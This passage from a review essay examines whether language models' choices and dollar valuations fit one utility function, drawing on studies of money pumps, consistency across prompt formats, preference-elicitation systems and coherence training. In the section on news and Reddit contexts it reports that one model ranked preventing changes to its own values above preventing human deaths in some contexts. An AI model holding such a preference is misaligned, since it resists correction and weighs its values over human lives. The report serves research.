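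An exchange in the comments below Thornley's essay is closer to the audit because it concerns an agent that names an amount of money for every swap. A critic proves that if this agent never loses money through a loop of swaps, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepts the proof but points out that avoiding circular preferences is a weaker condition than having a utility function.

If we also assume that the agent would accept the same amount to reverse a swap as it would pay to make it, then avoiding money pumps does require the amounts to fit a utility function. If the amounts around a loop of swaps didn't sum to zero, a trader could profit by taking the agent round it in one direction or the other. So every loop must sum to zero, and amounts with that property fit a single utility function. But the undecided traveller doesn't satisfy the assumption. They are sure to pay only up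 to $100 for y, and sure to go back to x only for $150 or more. An offer-pair query allows only one price, so it rules out by assumption the gap that Thornley's reply depends on.

Incomplete preferences may lead an agent to pass up sure gains. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* argues that avoiding sure losses is a weak requirement and that competent systems should also avoid passing up sure gains. If our traveller traded only when they clearly preferred the new option, they would refuse to pay $120 for y even when someone else was ready to give them x and $140 for it. *Why Not Subagents?* treats an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of utility maximisers and discusses the argument that the members would make contracts with one another, which would complete the committee's preferences. In a comment, Thornley objects that it considers only one decision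 rule, in which any member can veto a trade without looking ahead.

According to Harris's summary of *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales denies that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it requires maximising expected utility, and that we could predict the behaviour of agents that do maximise it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker conclusion that the arguments still show some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Any such pressure on dollar valuations would need a source, such as traders who exploit the contradictions or developers who train against them. Greater capability alone doesn't guarantee that the residuals will disappear.

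### Orderly choices within one format

Much of the evidence that models do have coherent preferences comes from binary choices about outcomes in the world. Mazeika and colleagues put each pair of outcomes to a model 20 times, ten in each order. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and by default their method selects about 9,000 of the most informative ones. They then gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and chose the curves that best fit the choices. The probability of choosing x over y is

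Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)]

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means differ by one standard deviation of the combined noise, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred option in 92.0% of pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% for random answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the larger models' internal activity using a linear formula. These results are hard to explain if the models choose at random.

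Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They wrote seven versions, from weakest to strongest, of outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. After checking these with another model, they kept 100 sets and compared every version with the same 30 statements, 20 times each. As an outcome improves, a model should never choose it less often against the same alternative. For example, a traveller who chooses a six-hour flight over the train should not choose the train over a five-hour flight at the same fare.

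Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the sequences never fell. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. They could recognise the improvement, but it didn't always carry over to other comparisons. The table shows the six models tested both with and without reasoning. A clear upward trend means that choices rose with the quality of the outcome by more than chance would explain:

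| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Clear upward trend, no reasoning | Clear upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
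| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

Reasoning reduced the number of reversals in five of the six models, most of all in the GPT-5.4 family. Size had no consistent effect, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings.

The improvement from reasoning may be smaller than it looks. A sequence also passes if the model's choices don't change, such as when it picks the same side against every version. Clear upward trends became less common with reasoning in all six models, so some sequences may have passed because the choices stopped changing. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the study, and its average curve was notably flat.

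The test is also strict, because one small dip in seven versions is enough to fail. If dips occurred independently, a dip at about one step in 12 would produce the average pass rate. This makes the results easier to reconcile with the low rate of circular choices that Mazeika and colleagues found. They sampled triples from a very varied list, while Ajayi and colleagues compared slightly different versions of one outcome, where close calls should be more common. Ford and colleagues cite research in which people also made circular choices mostly among options of nearly equal value. Together, the Mazeika and Ajayi studies suggest that models rank very different outcomes reliably and similar ones much less reliably.

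### The same choices in a news article and a Reddit post

The task in which a question appears can also change the fitted utilities. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between 50 outcomes in a neutral prompt and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They collected 122,500 choices per model and fitted separate utilities for each context.

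The overall rankings barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But on average, 60.8% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of contexts. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices, preventing changes to the AI's own values ranked above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions in the school essay, two in the video script, and none in the other contexts.

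Exchange rates between outcomes changed more. Trhlik and colleagues calculated them by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. Across the five contexts, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest for the median pair, and 1.89 times for human lives against money. Part of this spread is probably noise, which would make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest even if the true ratio stayed the same. Ratios are also very sensitive to small changes in a denominator near zero. If an outcome's utility moves from 0.1 to 0.2, every exchange rate that divides by it halves.

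These results fit the idea that the question creates the amounts, but there is another possible explanation. A model writing a video script has to speak as the presenter, so its choices may be a guess at what the presenter would prefer. Trhlik and colleagues say they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers about the user. They also note that the neutral prompt is itself a context, and its rankings were among the most unusual of the five. A utility function fitted under the neutral prompt therefore can't be relied on to predict the same model's choices in another task.

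### Choices that don't motivate

A money pump only works on an agent that acts on its stated preferences, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests something close to that. The researchers first fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the same seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Judges who couldn't see the promise then compared the two pieces of work.

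Across 8,400 pairs, work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and the effect was not significant for any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models could do better work when asked. Adding a direct appeal for effort raised the win rate to 76.8%, with a significant effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models also took some account of the promised outcomes. When the prize would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

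A preference doesn't have to affect effort, though. Someone can sincerely prefer one charity to another and write an equally good essay for either, especially if they doubt that the prize is real. The experiment does show that a well-fitting utility function isn't enough evidence that a model will work towards the outcomes it ranks highly.

### Why orderly choices don't guarantee matching amounts

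A model can pass every consistency test on its choices and still state amounts that conflict with them. The accuracy score measures only how often the fitted utilities correctly predict which of two outcomes the model chooses, so it doesn't depend on the size of the gap between their utilities.

Choice probabilities reflect the gap in utility between two options, because a larger gap should make a model choose the higher-utility option more often. But the fitted utilities measure that gap relative to the noise in the model's choices. Without choices that involve money, a researcher can't convert the gap into dollars to compare with the amounts the model states.

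For the same reason, the audit by Ford and colleagues doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues. It included no binary choices and no questions about the model's own preferences, and its quasi-linear rule is not part of Mazeika and colleagues' claim. Llama 3.3 70B appears in both studies. Mazeika and colleagues' linear formula predicted its choices better than those of two smaller Llama models, but most of its cross-format comparisons in the audit had mismatches. A model could produce both results if it ranks world events in an orderly way but is poor at pricing flights for a stranger.

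The audit does weaken the inference that a model with orderly choices will also give amounts that agree across formats. Both Ren and colleagues and Hung did study models' own preferences, and each found only partial agreement between formats. To claim that a model has one utility function in money, a researcher would have to collect its choices, separate valuations and direct comparisons for the same outcomes, and show that one set of values fits all three.

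## Acting on valuations that disagree

When two of a model's judgements conflict, developers have to decide which one a program will act on, even if they don't yet know whether the model has one utility function over money.

### Three systems that build on a model's judgements

Jovine and colleagues' system, LISTEN, uses a person's description of what they want to pick one item from a long list. In one version, LISTEN-U, the model proposes a weight for each attribute, such as price or duration. The program converts every attribute to a 0–1 scale, adds up each item's weighted attributes and picks the item with the highest total. It then shows the model that item, with its real price and full description, and asks for better weights. The main experiments repeated this process for 25 rounds.

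These weights imply a dollar value for an hour of travel time, although the program never prompts the model for one. Suppose the fares on the list span $500 and the durations span 10 hours, and the model gives price a weight of −0.5 and duration −0.3. An extra hour lowers a flight's score by 0.03 points and an extra dollar lowers it by 0.001, so avoiding an hour of travel is worth $30. The same model's direct comparisons between flights might imply a different figure.

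The other version, LISTEN-T, never calculates a utility. The program draws random batches of items, asks the model for the best item in each, and then asks it to choose among the winners. Ford and colleagues note that this still assumes all the choices follow one consistent ranking.

*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for problems that need repeated experiments, such as finding good dimensions for a car body. A person comments on the results in their own words, and the model uses these comments to judge which of two results the person would prefer, for up to 64 pairs per round. The program fits a utility to these judgments and uses it to choose the next designs to test. The fit allows for random mistakes, so an occasional wrong judgment does little harm, but a mistake the model makes every time becomes part of the fitted utility.

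*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) describes PEBOL, a program that asks the user yes-or-no questions written by a language model, such as whether the user likes films with patriotic themes. After each reply, a smaller model estimates the probability, w, that each film's description fits the stated preference. The program keeps two counts for every film, both starting at 1, and adds w to the first and 1 − w to the second. The film's expected utility is the first count divided by the total. If w is 0.9 after one question and 0.2 after the next, the expected utility goes from 0.5 to 0.63 and then to about 0.53. The program recommends the ten films with the highest expected utilities.

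### Good picks don't show that the inputs agree

All three systems did well in their own tests. LISTEN's picks tended to rank higher on an expert's list than those of simpler automatic methods. In a test with 100 restaurants, PEBOL scored 0.27 after ten questions, against 0.17 for the best system that relied on a language model alone. The score is the average of 1/rank for the restaurant the user wanted, counted as zero if it wasn't in the top ten. LILO found better designs in the early rounds than methods that were given the true utility of a few results. The users in the PEBOL and LILO tests were language models.

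Ford and colleagues point out that such results don't establish that answers to different prompts agree. The final pick depends only on which item comes first, and many utilities can put the same item first. For each set of items, Jovine and colleagues generated 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the top item was on the expert's shortlist. This happened 34% of the time for flights from Ithaca to Reston, though the shortlist had only 12 of the 216 flights, so a good pick on that route is weak evidence that the model's weights match the traveller's priorities. The figure was 0.25% for flights from Chicago to New York, so a good pick there is much stronger evidence.

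Persistent errors may also show up only later. In three synthetic tests, LILO's labels were right 85% of the time at first and over 90% later. In longer runs, the methods with access to true utilities caught up with LILO and sometimes overtook it. Kobalczyk and colleagues attribute this to limits on what a model can learn from its prompt, but persistently biased labels could have the same effect.

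### The cost of booking the wrong flight

In the two-flight example, x is better by $40 according to the item answers, but y is better by $10 according to the direct answer. Suppose the true difference lies between these figures. If the program books y, the traveller loses at most $40 by their own valuation, and if it books x, they lose at most $10. Booking x is therefore safer, even though the developer doesn't know which format is right.

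This rule minimises worst-case regret. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) uses it for high-stakes recommendations, such as policies for allocating kidneys, when there is time for only a moderate number of questions. With two options, the rule is to choose the one that is ahead at the midpoint of the range. Here that is x, by $15. If every difference in the range is equally likely, the traveller loses $1 on average by booking x and $16 by booking y.

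By the same calculation, asking the traveller could save them at most $10, so if replying is more trouble than that is worth, the program should book x without asking.

Allowing for random error in the averages doesn't change the choice. At the outer ends of the two 95% intervals, −$61 and +$25, choosing x risks $25 and choosing y risks $61, so x still carries the smaller risk.

But the true difference may lie outside the range given by the two formats. The model might underestimate how much this traveller dislikes x's airline, which would make both kinds of answer too favourable to x. If this shared error means the true difference could be up to $60 higher than either format implies, the range becomes −$40 to +$70. Booking x then risks losing $70 and booking y risks losing $40, so the rule picks y. If the shared error could be up to $60 in either direction, the range is −$100 to +$70. The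 rule picks x again, but the possible loss is now $70 instead of $10. A developer who can't put any limit on the shared error can't calculate a worst case, and getting more answers from the same model won't change that.

### What a developer can do

Ford and colleagues advise care in using models' judgements, because the answers depend on both the form of the question and the choice of model, but they don't conclude that the judgements are unusable. They suggest repeating the audit with an application's own items and prices before relying on numerical answers.

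The simplest precaution is to ask the model the question that the program has to answer. A direct comparison suits a choice between two flights, while an item query suits a decision about whether a flight is worth booking. The program then doesn't have to convert one kind of answer into another. Some evidence supports using comparisons when the task is to choose. LILO did worse when Kobalczyk and colleagues had the model score each result from 0 to 1 instead of comparing pairs. However, Ford and colleagues point out that this test also changed the statistical model and the designs that LILO went on to try. Long lists can also require many direct comparisons, and the audit's path mismatches are a reason not to reduce that number by adding up a chain of comparisons.

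A program can also combine both formats, but the fit needs a term for their disagreement. Weighting the two estimates only by their sampling errors puts y behind by $7 with a standard error of $6, which is far too small when the estimates are $50 apart. Suppose instead that each format also has its own persistent error, independent of the other's, with a standard deviation of $35, which would typically produce gaps of about $50. The combined estimate then puts y behind by $14 with a standard error of $26, leaving roughly a 29% chance that y is the better flight. This method's weakness is that the $35 is assumed, since the residuals don't show how the error divides between the formats or whether they share some of it. If the diagnostic checks have identified a cause, such as stretched item answers, the fit can model that cause instead.

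Another option is to ask the user about disputed pairs. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) describes a system that asks about a preference only if it affects the available options and isn't already clear from the conversation. If the user has already said that they like cold drinks, it asks about sweetness and healthiness. A booking program could ask whenever the two formats rank a pair of flights differently. Each model in the audit had between one and six supported reversals in 48 pairs, so the questions might be infrequent, although a real shortlist of similar flights could produce more. The program would never ask about pairs where both formats give the same wrong answer.

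Ford and colleagues also suggest choosing a more consistent model, but which model is more consistent depends on what the program does. For flights, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the smallest lack of fit but two supported reversals in 18 comparisons, while GPT-OSS 120B had a larger lack of fit and no reversals. Lack of fit, which is an error in dollars, matters more if the program quotes amounts, while reversals matter more if it only picks a flight. These counts are too small to choose between the models, so a developer would need more comparisons. The test should also use the same reasoning setting as the program, since reasoning can change how consistent a model is.

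Measuring fidelity requires checking the model's answers against human answers, which Ford and colleagues recommend wherever possible. Pairs on which the formats disagree are an efficient place to start, because a user's choice between the two flights matches exactly one format. With 30 such pairs, each from a different user, one format would have to match at least 21 of the choices to rule out an even split at the 5% level.

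The answers should come from the users. Jovine and colleagues asked other people to read a description and pick the best item for its writer. The best of these picks were very good, but many people chose an item that wasn't on the writer's shortlist. The evidence is limited, with only four picks per set of items, but it suggests that a stranger's pick is a poor substitute for the user's own answer.

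### Penalising contradictions in training

Developers could try to remove the contradictions through training. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using representation theorems, which state that behaviour satisfies certain axioms exactly when some well-defined objective could explain it. The developer generates artificial problems, has the model answer them in a fixed role, and calculates a penalty that is zero when one objective fits all the answers. The penalty requires no human labels and can serve as a test score or as part of the training loss.

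One penalty for inconsistent probabilities is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%. A bettor can charge it 30 cents for a ticket that pays 50 cents if it rains, and 25 cents for one that pays 50 cents if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the bettor is certain to make 5 cents. The stakes are the two 50-cent payouts, which total a dollar, so the penalty is 0.05.

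Another penalty applies to spending. Suppose a model with $100 buys basket A when basket B would have cost $90. After prices change, it spends $100 on B when A would have cost $95. The first purchase implies that A is better than B, and the second implies the opposite. The contradiction disappears if we count only rejected baskets that cost less than 95% of the budget, so the penalty is again 0.05. A third penalty tests whether investments with uncertain returns fit one set of beliefs and one utility function.

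Andrews would also describe the same problem in several wordings and penalise contradictions between the answers. None of his three penalties compares item queries with offer-pair queries, but a developer could add one that does, using the average squared cross-format residual over many invented offers.

Andrews reports no experiments of his own. He cites Kim and colleagues (2026), who reduced one kind of incoherence in models' predictions by training on a self-consistency penalty. He also cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on the outcomes of forecasts and found fewer exploitable contradictions, even though the training didn't target them. Both results concern probabilities, so they don't show that the method would work on prices.

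The spending penalty may have little to correct in simple problems. Andrews cites Chen and colleagues (2023), who gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods and found average consistency scores above 0.997 out of 1. He suggests that problems with more goods and budgets could reveal more violations.

### Consistent answers that are still wrong

Andrews warns that coherence is not enough for good behaviour. A model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function, so he presents the penalties as an addition to other training signals.

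The two flights show how this could happen with prices. Suppose the traveller's true values are $300 for x and $450 for y. The direct answer of +$10 is then right, and the item answer for y is $50 too low. A penalty on the residual doesn't indicate which answer to change. Training might raise the item answer to $450, but it could also lower the direct answer to −$40. In the second case, the model would be consistent but would favour the wrong flight in both formats, whereas before training its direct answer favoured the right one.

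The model could also remove every residual by valuing all flights equally. If it answers $300 to every item query and its direct answer is only the difference in fares (−$140 for these two flights), it passes every test. The program would then book the cheapest flight for everyone, including the traveller who mainly wants a short trip.

Averaging can hide a mismatch in a similar way. If a program averages −$40 from one format and +$10 from the other, it gets −$15, which doesn't show that the two disagreed. If the true difference is +$10, the program books the wrong flight because the average has the wrong sign. Averaging helps when the two formats err in opposite directions, because the errors partly cancel. But if the true difference is +$40, both formats are too low, and the average is $55 too low.

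Consistency and accuracy sometimes improve together. TrustJudge's remedy reduced conflicts between scores and verdicts and raised agreement with the reference verdicts. Andrews cites Paleka and colleagues (2025), who found that more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate. Both groups of researchers had reference verdicts or outcomes to check against. A developer would need travellers' own answers, kept out of the training data, to check whether more consistent prices are closer to what those travellers would pay.
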